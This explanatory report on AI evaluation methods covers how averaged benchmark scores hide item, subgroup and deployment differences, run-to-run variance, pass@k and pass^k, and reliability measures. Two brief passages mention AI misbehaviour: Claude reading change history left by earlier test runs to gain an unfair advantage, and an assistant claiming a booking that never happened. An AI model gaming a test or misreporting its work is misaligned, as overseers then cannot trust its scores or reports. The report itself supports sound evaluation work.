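# Evaluating AI systems by instance, subgroup and deployment rather than by averages

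## What is being averaged in an AI test score?

In an AI evaluation, people give an AI system a set of tasks and grade the results. Most of the systems in this report run on large language models, which are programs that produce text one fragment at a time. With added software, they can also search the web, edit files or book a flight. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grading rule, and developers usually report the result as one number, the average score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measurement, describes a typical case in which a model answered 430 of 500 questions correctly and scored 86%.

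People who read an average score often want to know whether the system will handle the case in front of them, whether it works as well for one group of users as for another, and whether a laboratory result will hold in a clinic or a call centre. Evaluation by instance, subgroup and deployment tries to measure these things directly. It needs more precise terms than "the model scored 86%", and the simplest way to introduce them is to show how a score is built from its parts.

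### From one attempt to one number

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service assistant. Before any test starts, someone chooses the model, its instructions, the tools it can use (such as the order database), the settings, and the software that serves it. Together these make up a configuration. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, says that a test of an "agent", a model that uses tools over many steps, measures the model and the software around it working together.

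The testers then give the configuration an item, which is one question or task. One attempt at the item is a run, which a grader marks. The grader can be a person, a program that checks the answer against a key, or another language model. The mark can depend on whether the grader looks at the run's transcript or its outcome. Anthropic distinguishes the two because an assistant can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

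Terms for items and runs vary. Anthropic's engineers call them "tasks" and "trials". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "test item" and "trial". It is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is made up of nine countries and the European Union.

Suppose the shop tests four items with five runs each, and the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

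| Item | Passes in 5 runs | Item average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change a delivery address | 5 | 1.0 |
| Refund a return that arrived in time | 4 | 0.8 |
| Decline a refund for a late return | 2 | 0.4 |
| Untangle a double charge across two accounts | 1 | 0.2 |

The score is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.60, or 60%. Each item average estimates a per-item success rate, the probability that this configuration passes the item in one run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on item i as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the expected score on that item and εᵢ is random variation from run to run, which averages to zero. With pass-or-fail marks, xᵢ is the per-item success rate.

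Written in general form, with pᵢ for the average on item i, the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights add up to 1.

In a plain average every item has weight 1/n, so each kind of item counts in proportion to how many of that kind the test's author happened to include. If the shop adds four more address changes, all as easy as the first, the score becomes (5 × 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 8 = 80%. The assistant is no better, but address changes now carry five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. A tester can also set the weights on purpose. If address changes make up 70% of real requests and the other three kinds 10% each, weighting by those shares gives a score of 84%.

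The score is the same whether the tester averages over runs or items first, as long as every item gets the same number of runs. If one item gets extra runs and the tester pools all the marks, the tester unintentionally gives that item more weight.

A test score also depends on the grader. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce the computations in published research. According to Anthropic, one of its researchers then found ambiguous task descriptions, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After these faults were fixed and the model was run with less restrictive software around it, it scored 95%. Part of the rise came from the fixes and part from the software, but how much each contributed cannot be determined from the two scores alone.

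### Three meanings of "instance"

In machine learning, an instance is often a single example in a dataset, such as the late return in the table above. This report uses *item* instead, both for such an example and for a real case that someone gives the system outside a test.

In discussions of harm and fairness, an instance may be a person affected by a system's output, such as a loan applicant whom a bank turns down on the system's advice. This report calls such a person an *affected person*. Items and affected persons need not match one to one, since one customer may send the shop ten requests, and a summary of a family's medical history is one item that affects several people.

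Engineers use "instance" to mean a program in operation. On a busy day the shop may start 200 instances of its assistant, each talking to a different customer. Each is a *running copy*, which is one active execution of a configuration, with its own context and memory.

### Why the same question can get different answers

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a fragment of text) that might come next. The serving software then randomly draws one token using those probabilities. This draw, called sampling, is the most familiar source of variation between runs. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. At zero, the software always picks that token.

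Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make a test repeatable, unless zero is the setting one wants to study. Changing the temperature changes the system being tested. For example, a model's chance of answering correctly on a true-or-false test might range evenly across the questions from one third to certainty. At the ordinary temperature, its expected score is two thirds. At zero, it always passes the questions on which its chance was above one half and always fails those on which it was below, so its expected score rises to three quarters.

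Temperature zero does not make the output fully repeatable either. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) describes how the make-up of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds. These last-digit differences can change which token is chosen only when two candidates are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) illustrates this with the sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", which continues with "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another. The model generates the rest of the text from that word, so the two answers can become very different.

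Hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 settings that differed in processor type, number of processors and batch size. Output varied across them even at temperature zero, though much less when the computation used 32-bit numbers instead of shorter ones.

The remaining cause is context, meaning everything the model receives as input during a run, including the instructions, the question, earlier turns of the conversation, documents and results from tools. Even small differences in context can change a response. Stanford AIMS Lab's examples include the layout of a question and the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice list. Such changes technically give the model a different input, but a user may still consider it the same question.

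### Copies, memory and resets

The weights of a model are the numbers that training produced, and in ordinary use they stay fixed. To copy a model is to copy the file that holds them, and the copy is exact. It is not yet a copy of the shop's assistant, which also needs the same instructions, tools, settings and serving software. Even a duplicate of the whole configuration lacks what a particular running copy has picked up along the way, which is its state: the conversation so far, stored memory, files, and changes it has made to its surroundings. (Memory, in products of this sort, is typically text saved outside the weights, which the software puts back into the context later.)

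A reset returns a running copy to an earlier state, usually an empty one. It erases the conversation and stored notes and restores the files, if the tester included them in the reset. It does not change the weights or undo effects outside the operator's reach, such as an email already sent.

In a stateless test, every item goes to a freshly reset copy. Anthropic recommends a clean environment for every run, because leftovers from earlier runs can raise or lower scores. Full disks or cached data can make several runs fail together, and in some of the company's internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the change history that earlier runs had left behind. Resetting also allows repeated trials that are impossible with people. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a model can attempt the same question afresh any number of times, whereas a person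 cannot completely forget their previous thoughts and a doctor cannot undo a treatment. It is disputed whether the 200 running copies at the shop are one system or 200, and the answer affects what such repeated attempts can establish.

### Standard error and confidence interval

Another equally good set of items would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the observed score and the score on an endless supply of similar items. For pass-or-fail marks with one run per item, Miller gives the formula √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items.

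Wang gives an example of a test with 100 true-or-false questions, of which system A gets 50 right. The standard error of A's score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 40% to 60%. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh sets of 100 questions and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. System B gets 52 of the same questions right, a two-question lead that chance could easily produce. Using 400 questions instead of 100 would halve the standard error to 2.5 points.

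The formula relies on a large-sample approximation, the central limit theorem, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, a system that passes all 20 items on a test gets a standard error of zero, even though 20 items are too few to show that it would never fail.

When each item has several runs, the tester should average the runs for each item and compute the standard error from those averages, because five answers to one question are not five independently chosen questions. Extra runs still reduce the standard error, up to a point. In one of Miller's worked cases, where the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per item cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third compared with one run, and four cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because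 the remaining variance comes from the choice of items.

An interval also depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test's own items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar items. If system A answers the same way every time, its score of 50% is its exact benchmark accuracy, but as an estimate of generalized accuracy it still has a standard error of 5 points.

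### The layers at which results vary

A model's results can vary between runs of the same question and from one question to another. Two groups of questions can have the same average score but different amounts of each kind of variation. NIST researchers tested 22 language models, and a set of them averaged roughly 83% on each of two groups of questions, one about simple tables and one about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent from run to run, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic questions, more of the variation was between runs of the same question.

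The level above the item is the subgroup, a set of items or people that share a stated property such as a language, an age band or a school subject. NIST found that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, were harder for the tested models than the physics or biology questions.

A deployment is a configuration used in a particular place, by particular users, for a particular purpose. Stanford AIMS Lab imagines a model that scores 95% on medical questions from textbooks and is then used in a clinic, where the questions are messier and the information is ambiguous. Even if the model is unchanged, it may not score as well there.

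Results can also vary with the configuration, including parts the tester does not control. Companies that host the same model may shorten its context, or round its weights to save memory, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that capabilities can differ materially between providers. The network asks testers to record the provider along with the settings.

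Using a language model as the grader adds another source of variation. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran GPT-4.1 three times on the same two models' answers to 500 prompts, with identical instructions at temperature zero, to judge which answer was better. The overall scores were 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100. On average, 21.2% of the prompts changed result (win, tie or loss) between any two runs. The overall score moved little because the changes went both ways. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. The choice of judge can affect the score more than rerunning the same judge does. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences between judges account for over 94% of the variance of the benchmark score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, at the study's default settings.

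Separating these layers requires a test that varies them separately. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) models a score as an overall mean plus terms for the system, the item, the judge, their combinations and the run. The study ran each combination of system, item and judge three times, because a single run can't distinguish run-to-run noise from a real effect specific to that combination.

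## What does an average conceal, and when is it enough?

A test score averages over all of these layers. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023), Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argued that an overall score gives little help in predicting how a system will perform in a particular situation, and that researchers rarely publish the results for individual test items that would let others work this out.

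A program that classified faces as male or female was right 90% of the time, but it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. On a test with only light-skinned faces, the same program would have scored far higher. The leaderboard of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, averages scores across tasks, so a task about sports counts as much as one about cause and effect. Researchers seldom explain such choices.

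Item results can also show how a system gets its answers and which cases it misses. Researchers found that an image classifier that seemed excellent at recognising ships and horses relied on the background or on watermarks naming the source of the picture. In breast cancer screening, an AI system did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found. Those misses, which the overall comparison doesn't show, give a hospital a reason to use both the system and radiologists.

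Burnell and colleagues recommend that researchers break results down by features likely to affect performance and explain how they calculated any average. They also recommend designing benchmarks that vary those features deliberately, labeling every item, and publishing each system's result on each item along with the items' labels and features. They cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results, and according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), researchers still rarely share item-level data. Researchers can still report averages under these recommendations. Burnell and colleagues grant that an average shows performance at a glance and makes systems easy to compare, and they want researchers to weigh the resources a detailed breakdown requires against the harm a failure could do.

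### How the mix of items sets the score

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 customer questions, 900 in English and 100 in Spanish. It gets 855 of the English questions right (95%) and 65 of the Spanish ones (65%), so its average accuracy is 92%. A Spanish-speaking customer who relies on that average will expect about one in twelve answers to be wrong, when about one in three will be.

With equal numbers of questions in each language, the same assistant would score 80%. Its score is 65 + 30w, where w is the share of questions in English. The 12-point drop from 92 to 80 is the change in that share (40 percentage points) times the gap in accuracy between the languages (30 points). If the assistant were equally accurate in both languages, the mix of questions would not affect its score.

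Published benchmarks have different mixes of subjects even when people use them for the same purpose. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) labelled the questions of 54 benchmarks by subject. People use three of them to measure general ability: MixEval, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects) and Chatbot Arena, where users write prompts and vote on the models' answers. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the questions in Chatbot Arena and more than half in the other two. These shares are approximate because a language model assigned the subjects, and it matched the reference labels about 87% of the time.

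### When the better system scores lower

Suppose a rival assistant was given a different test, with 500 questions in each language. For now, we will assume that the percentages are the two systems' true success rates.

| | English | Spanish | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | 855 of 900 (95%) | 65 of 100 (65%) | 92% |
| Rival | 480 of 500 (96%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 83% |

The rival is better in both languages, but its mean is nine points lower. This is Simpson's paradox, in which the overall comparison is the reverse of the comparison within every subgroup. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), which tests whether language models notice statistical traps, includes an example with invented medical data in which a drug appears to help patients overall but harms them within each age group.

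The rival scored lower because half of its questions were in Spanish, compared with a tenth of the assistant's, and both systems do worse in Spanish. A tester can compare them fairly by giving each language the same weight for both systems. On the assistant's mix, the rival would score 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 70 = 93.4%, compared with the assistant's 92%. For any English share w, the rival's score is 70 + 26w and its lead is 5 − 4w, so it is always ahead by between one and five points.

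The paradox cannot arise when both systems answer the same items and the tester weights them the same way. It can arise when people compare scores from separate tests, such as customer logs from two shops or versions of a benchmark in two languages. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* describes a case where it could easily arise. In the Korean counterpart of MMLU, 76.1% of the questions are about science, technology, engineering and mathematics, while the English test leans towards the humanities and social science. A model that is worse at physics than at history could score lower on the Korean test even if its Korean were perfect.

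Testing every model on the same items doesn't make one ranking valid for every purpose. Among the 15 models that the same researchers tested in English, 29.5% of pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. For pairs whose overall scores were within five points, the median difference in overall score was 1.24 points, but the models typically differed by 4.70 points within subject categories. Part of that contrast arises because leads in opposite directions cancel in an overall score but not in an average of absolute differences. Sampling noise also raises the category figure. The changes of order are more useful to someone choosing a model for a science classroom, although some of these will also be near-ties.

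### Duplicate questions

A benchmark's author can also accidentally change the weights by including the same question twice. In the Google DeepMind paper *Spectral Ratings*, Kaisers, Gemp and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with invented models. One model scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 on three unrelated prompts, for a mean of 0.57. Another, a specialist, scores 0, 0 and 1, for a mean of 0.33. Adding one copy of the third prompt changes the means to 0.45 and 0.50, which puts the specialist ahead.

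They then looked for duplicates in a set of 14,042 MMLU questions and found 106 that appeared twice, 78 of them under both "clinical knowledge" and "college medicine". To find near-duplicates, they used embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. By that measure, 740 of the questions, about 5%, were unusually close to another question, including the 212 entries that were exact copies. Some of the rest are not repeats. For example, one question asks which statement is true of a price ceiling, while its near-duplicate asks about a price floor, and the correct answers differ.

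Their remedy is to give less weight to questions in crowded regions. The weight on item i is

wᵢ = hᵢ/d, with hᵢ = vᵢᵀ(VᵀV + γI)⁻¹vᵢ.

Here vᵢ is the item's embedding, scaled to length 1; V is the table of all the embeddings; d is the number of entries in each embedding; I is the identity matrix; and γ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable where there are few items. hᵢ shrinks as more embeddings point in the same direction as vᵢ. In the three-prompt example with γ = 0, two copies of a prompt each get half its original weight, so the ratings remain 0.57 and 0.33.

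On real questions, this protection is strong but incomplete. Kaisers and colleagues prove that exact copies of a question can shift a model's rating by only a limited amount, however many copies there are. The limit is the difference between the model's score on the copied question and the score predicted from its other results, divided by d, the number of entries in the question's embedding. With the 768-entry embeddings they used for MMLU, that is at most about 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, had already given a method in which copies don't change the ratings. It treats models and prompts as moves in a game, and rates a model by how much a player would lose by switching to it from a stable combination of strategies. They wanted this property partly because anyone can submit prompts to Chatbot Arena any number of times, and could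 raise a model's rating by submitting many prompts that suit it.

The correction makes little difference for MMLU itself. Deleting the 106 extra copies could not move any model's score by more than about three quarters of a point. When Kaisers and colleagues ranked 76 models by the plain average and by their own rating, the two rankings ordered 21 of the 2,850 pairs differently. Averaging by subject first, so that each of the 57 subjects counts equally, changed the order of 55 pairs, so this routine choice about how to average mattered more than the duplicates did.

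Other tests have proportionally more exact copies. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) reports 821 groups of identical questions in TMMLU+, a Traditional Chinese benchmark, covering 1,720 of its 23,072 items. Duplicates also make a score look more precise than it is. A human reviewer for *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) found only 346 distinct tasks among 420 questions written by language models. Six of the questions were versions of a well-known puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. A margin of error based on 346 tasks is about 10% wider than one based on 420.

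Removing the influence of repetition is not always an improvement. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) objects that spectral ratings replace a bias in the choice of prompts with whatever biases the embedding program has. A more basic problem is that repetition in a test can match how a system is actually used. For the online shop where 70% of real requests were address changes, a test with the same share of them is repetitive but correctly weighted.

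### When an average is enough

A manager who has to pick one assistant for all of a shop's requests needs an average. The success rate multiplied by the number of requests gives the expected number of successes, and a breakdown doesn't change that figure. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, despite its criticisms, calls aggregate scores "vital for high-level progress tracking". An average is enough for a deployment decision if the test has the same mix of requests as actual use, errors are about equally serious, it is acceptable for gains to some people to offset losses to others, and failures are not correlated.

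A random sample of last month's requests would meet the requirement about the mix if next month's customers ask for similar things. If 90% of them write in English, the right forecast for the assistant described above is 92%. If the shop then opens a branch in a city where half the customers write in Spanish, the right forecast for that branch is 80%. Testers can sometimes get the mix from records of real use. According to AI Evaluation Digest, OpenAI has shown that having a model write the next turn of recorded conversations can often replace a simulated environment. Votes from Chatbot Arena are a weaker basis for most purposes because its users may not represent everyone else's needs, as Marris and colleagues note.

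An imperfect match between test and deployment does little harm if the system is about equally good at everything in the test. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) checked how even performance was on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks with 36 models. The researchers grouped the questions on which a model behaved similarly and computed an index from 0 to 1, which is high when accuracy is even across the groups and no group dominates. They then removed questions that were too similar to others and checked whether overall accuracy changed. It stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. The difference is probably somewhat exaggerated, because they removed as little as 5% of the questions where the index was high and up to half where it was low. Still, it suggests that the average is a fair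 summary of some benchmarks and a poor one of others, and that a tester can find out which.

Failures cost about the same when an assistant sorts incoming emails by topic and every mistake takes a clerk a minute to put right. When an assistant handles refunds, some failures can cost far more than others. Suppose one assistant fails on 80 of 1,000 requests and each failure costs £2 of staff time, or £160 in total. Another fails on 50, but five of those failures send £100 to the wrong account, so its total is 45 × £2 + 5 × £100 = £590. The second assistant has the higher score, 95% against 92%, but its failures cost more than three times as much. A tester who knows the costs can fix this by weighting each failure by its cost, which gives another average.

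Weights help less when some people gain and others lose. A programmer whose coding assistant saves her ten minutes on one file and wastes four on another is six minutes better off. But suppose an update to the shop's assistant raises its accuracy in English from 95% to 97% and lowers it in Spanish from 65% to 55%. On the original mix, the mean rises from 92% to 92.8%, but Spanish-speaking customers get nothing from the improvement in English. Changes to individual items between versions can cancel out in the same way. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), researchers trained language models to be less biased about one attribute and checked for side effects on others. The pooled results showed none, but when the researchers separated the questions by context, they found significantly worse results on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. Whether a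 loss like this is acceptable depends on what the operator owes the people who bear it, which more data would not settle.

The last requirement concerns how failures are spread over time and across users. If an assistant fails independently on 8% of 1,000 daily requests, the shop can expect an average of 80 failures a day, with between about 63 and 97 on most days, and can hire enough staff to handle them. An assistant that works perfectly on 92 days out of 100 and fails on every request on the other eight has the same average failure rate, but on each of those eight days, staff hired to handle about 80 failures would face 1,000. Correlated failure is therefore a reason to look at the worst day as well as the mean.

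### Finer results are noisier

Even when one of these conditions fails, a breakdown may be too imprecise to use. The assistant's Spanish score of 65% comes from 100 questions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 74%. The interval for English, with 900 questions, is about 94% to 96%. The 30-point gap between the languages is far too large to be chance. But if the figures in the table are test results rather than true success rates, they don't show that the rival is better in either language. Its five-point lead in Spanish has a margin of error of about ten points, and its one-point lead in English has a margin of about two.

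Looking at many subgroups makes false alarms likely. Suppose a tester divides 1,000 items into 20 groups of 50, and the system's true success rate is 92% in each. The worst group will typically score about 84% by luck alone. If the tester runs a separate significance test on each group at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Because of this risk, Burnell and colleagues advise researchers to use large and varied sets of items, to correct for the number of comparisons and, where possible, to name the important features before looking at the results.

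Building large sets is the hardest part of following that advice. To cut the margin of error on the Spanish comparison from ten points to five, the testers would need about 670 Spanish questions for each system. They would need fewer if both systems answered the same questions and tended to fail on the same ones.

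## How reliably does a system handle one particular case?

The finest possible breakdown is a single item. It is easier to get more data on one item than on a subgroup such as Spanish questions, because a tester can repeat the same question as often as the budget allows instead of needing new ones. If the system passes c out of m runs, c/m estimates p, its success rate on that item.

This rate describes one configuration and one grader, so a different assistant could handle the same refund much more reliably. The estimate also assumes that the runs are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the usual formulas for repeated trials hold when earlier attempts leave external state unchanged. If the first run pays out a refund and nobody restores the database, the second run is a different task.

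### How many runs are enough

The earlier formula for the standard error also applies to repeated runs of one item. With m runs and a success rate of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/m), which is largest when p is one half. The shop's assistant passed the refund item in 4 of 5 runs. An exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate on that item extends from about 28% to 99%, so five runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

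| Runs of one item | Margin of error if the true rate is 50% | Failure rate still plausible after no failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | about 44 points | 45% |
| 20 | 22 points | 14% |
| 100 | 10 points | 3% |
| 400 | 5 points | 0.7% |

The last column gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate for an item the system passed every time. For example, a system with a 55% success rate on an item has a 5% chance of passing it five times in a row. A shop that can tolerate one wrong answer in a hundred on one kind of refund would need about 300 runs without a failure to be reasonably sure of meeting that standard. The studies in this section used between 3 and 50 runs per item.

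### Passing once and passing every time

Suppose two systems both have a mean score of 80%. The even system succeeds 80% of the time on every item. The split system always succeeds on eight items in ten and never on the other two. Two measures tell them apart. For one item with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance of at least one success in k runs;

pass^k = p^k, the chance of success in all k runs.

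The figure for a whole test is the average over its items.

| | Even system | Split system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |

A programmer with an automatic check for correct code might prefer the even system, because she can rerun it until the code passes. A shop can't issue a refund repeatedly and keep the best attempt, so it would be better off with the split system, provided it can identify the two kinds of request that always fail and send them to staff.

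Pass^5 is calculated by raising each case's success rate to the fifth power and then averaging the results. Raising the mean score to the fifth power instead gives 33% for both systems, which is wrong for the split one. For a system with a mean of 80%, pass^5 can range from 33% to 80%.

Chen and colleagues introduced pass@k in 2021 for models that write code, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses both measures on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 runs each. A tester who has seen c passes in m runs can estimate them by counting groups of k runs:

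pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k)/C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. If a system passes 4 of 5 runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. All ten pairs contain at least one pass, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that substituting c/m for p in p^k overstates pass^k on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the kth power by more than an unlucky set lowers it. For example, if a system passes an item half the time and the tester does five runs, this estimate of pass^5 averages 11%, when the true value is 3%. The counting formula is right on average, but when k equals m it can return only 0 or 100% for each item.

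Real systems fall between one that has the same chance of success on every task and one that always solves the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models, each with two agent programs and two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. One configuration of DeepSWE-preview had a mean score of 34.4%, a pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) of 52.9% and a pass^5 (five successes in five attempts) of 15.5%. One configuration of Devstral-2 had a mean score of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Its pass^5 would be about 10% if it had the same chance on every task, and 63.5% if it always solved the same tasks. The actual figure is much closer to the latter, though a good part of Devstral-2's score still depends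 on luck.

Chance differences early in a run can affect its outcome. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought differently. One run went on to search a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the run that searched the directory ended in a working repair. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's mean score with one of the agent programs from 31.4% to 20.4%, a practical example of Miller's warning that changing the temperature changes the system.

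There is less evidence about the newest models. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical tasks, reports three runs per task. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash made every decision correctly in at least one of the three runs (pass@3) on 54% of tasks, and in all three (pass^3) on 31%. On another group, GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 were equal, so it got each task right in either all three runs or none. Three runs are too few to establish that a model will always or never get a particular task right.

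### What more runs can and cannot fix

Extra runs can make a mean score only so precise, as the first section showed, because the variance of a mean has two parts. Miller set out the split for language-model tests in 2024, and Milletarì and Kundu extend it to agents. With n items and m runs of each,

variance of the mean = V_between/n + V_within/(n × m).

V_between is the variance of success rates across items. V_within is the average of p(1 − p), the variance between runs of the same item. Adding items reduces both parts, while adding runs per item reduces only the second.

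The two systems with a mean of 80% are the extreme cases. The even system has a V_between of 0 and a V_within of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while the split system has a V_between of 0.16 and a V_within of 0. With 100 items and one run of each, both have a standard error of 4 points, and there is no way to tell them apart from the results. With ten runs of each item, the even system's standard error falls to 1.3 points, while the split system's stays at 4.

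Treating runs as separate items, the mistake described in the first section, hides this limit. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, with the tasks' success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The mean success rate was 48.25%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but pooling the 400 results gave 2.5. Adding runs made the pooled figure even smaller, although the test still contained only 20 tasks.

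If the tester cares only about the items in the test, V_between drops out, and enough runs can make the mean as precise as anyone likes. Bjarnason and colleagues worked out how many runs it takes to compare two systems in this way. Over ten passes through the same 500 tasks, the lowest and highest scores of a single configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The number of runs per item that each system needs is roughly

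m = 15.7 × σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the score from one pass to the next and δ is the improvement to be detected. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. At the median σ of 1.5 points, a two-point improvement takes 9 runs and a one-point improvement takes 36. Many published comparisons use one.

With a fixed number of runs, measuring average performance and measuring reliability on a single case call for opposite test designs. A tester with 1,000 runs gets the most precise estimate of the average by running 1,000 items once each, but learns almost nothing about how reliably the system handles any one item. If the tester instead ran 20 items 50 times each, they would learn a good deal about those 20 but get a much less precise estimate of the average.

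### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous to divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all. Consistency is whether repeated runs produce similar results, take similar steps and cost similar amounts. Robustness is whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success. Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

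Their measure of consistency averages (2p̂ − 1)² over items, where p̂ is the share of an item's runs that passed. An item scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. The split system would score 1 and the even system 0.36. Since a system that fails everything also scores 1, the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring consistency separately from accuracy because current agents are far from always right. They accept that a system that was always right would also be consistent. Among systems with the same accuracy, they prefer one that fails on a fixed set of tasks, because its developers can find those tasks and add safeguards for them.

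The study tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench whose answers other researchers had verified. Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents often failed on repeat runs of tasks they could solve. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with tool errors and changed data formats, and the newer ones broke fewer rules.

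The consistency measure has a flaw when runs are few. Even if an agent passes an item exactly half the time, five runs can't split evenly, and sometimes all five agree by chance. The expected value of the measure is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/m.

If a system has a 0.5 chance of success on an item, its true consistency is 0, but the consistency measured from five runs averages 0.2. If the true consistency is q, five runs give 0.2 + 0.8q on average, so a reported 0.6 corresponds to a true value of about 0.5. A tester can remove this bias by multiplying each item's measured value by the number of runs, m, subtracting 1 and dividing by m − 1.

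The finding that consistency is low still holds, because the true values are even lower. But this shrinks every difference between models by a fifth, including any improvement over time. It has little effect on the overall reliability score, because consistency of results makes up only a ninth of that score. The choice of tests matters more, because there were only two, one of them with 26 tasks, and the researchers used a single agent program for each. They also set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, which they say may make agents look more reliable than they are in ordinary use.

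### The same case in different words

Rerunning an item repeats its exact wording, but customers word the same request in different ways. Suppose an assistant always handles a request correctly in three of its five common phrasings and never in the other two. Repeated runs of any one phrasing would give perfectly consistent results, and the tester would estimate a success rate of either 100% or 0%. If customers used the five phrasings equally often, the true rate would be 60%. A tester who wants to know how reliably the assistant handles the request should therefore use other wordings in some of the runs.

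Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. They then divided accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Across the two tests, models differed more in their sensitivity to wording than in their sensitivity to technical faults. The researchers suggest that a booking system allows only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on an open question the same misreading can lead an agent to run a different web search, and the error then grows.

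These ratios probably understate how much wording matters for a particular case. If a paraphrase turns ten passes into failures and ten failures into passes, the ratio stays at 1. On the other hand, a paraphrase that changed the meaning of a task would count against the agent.

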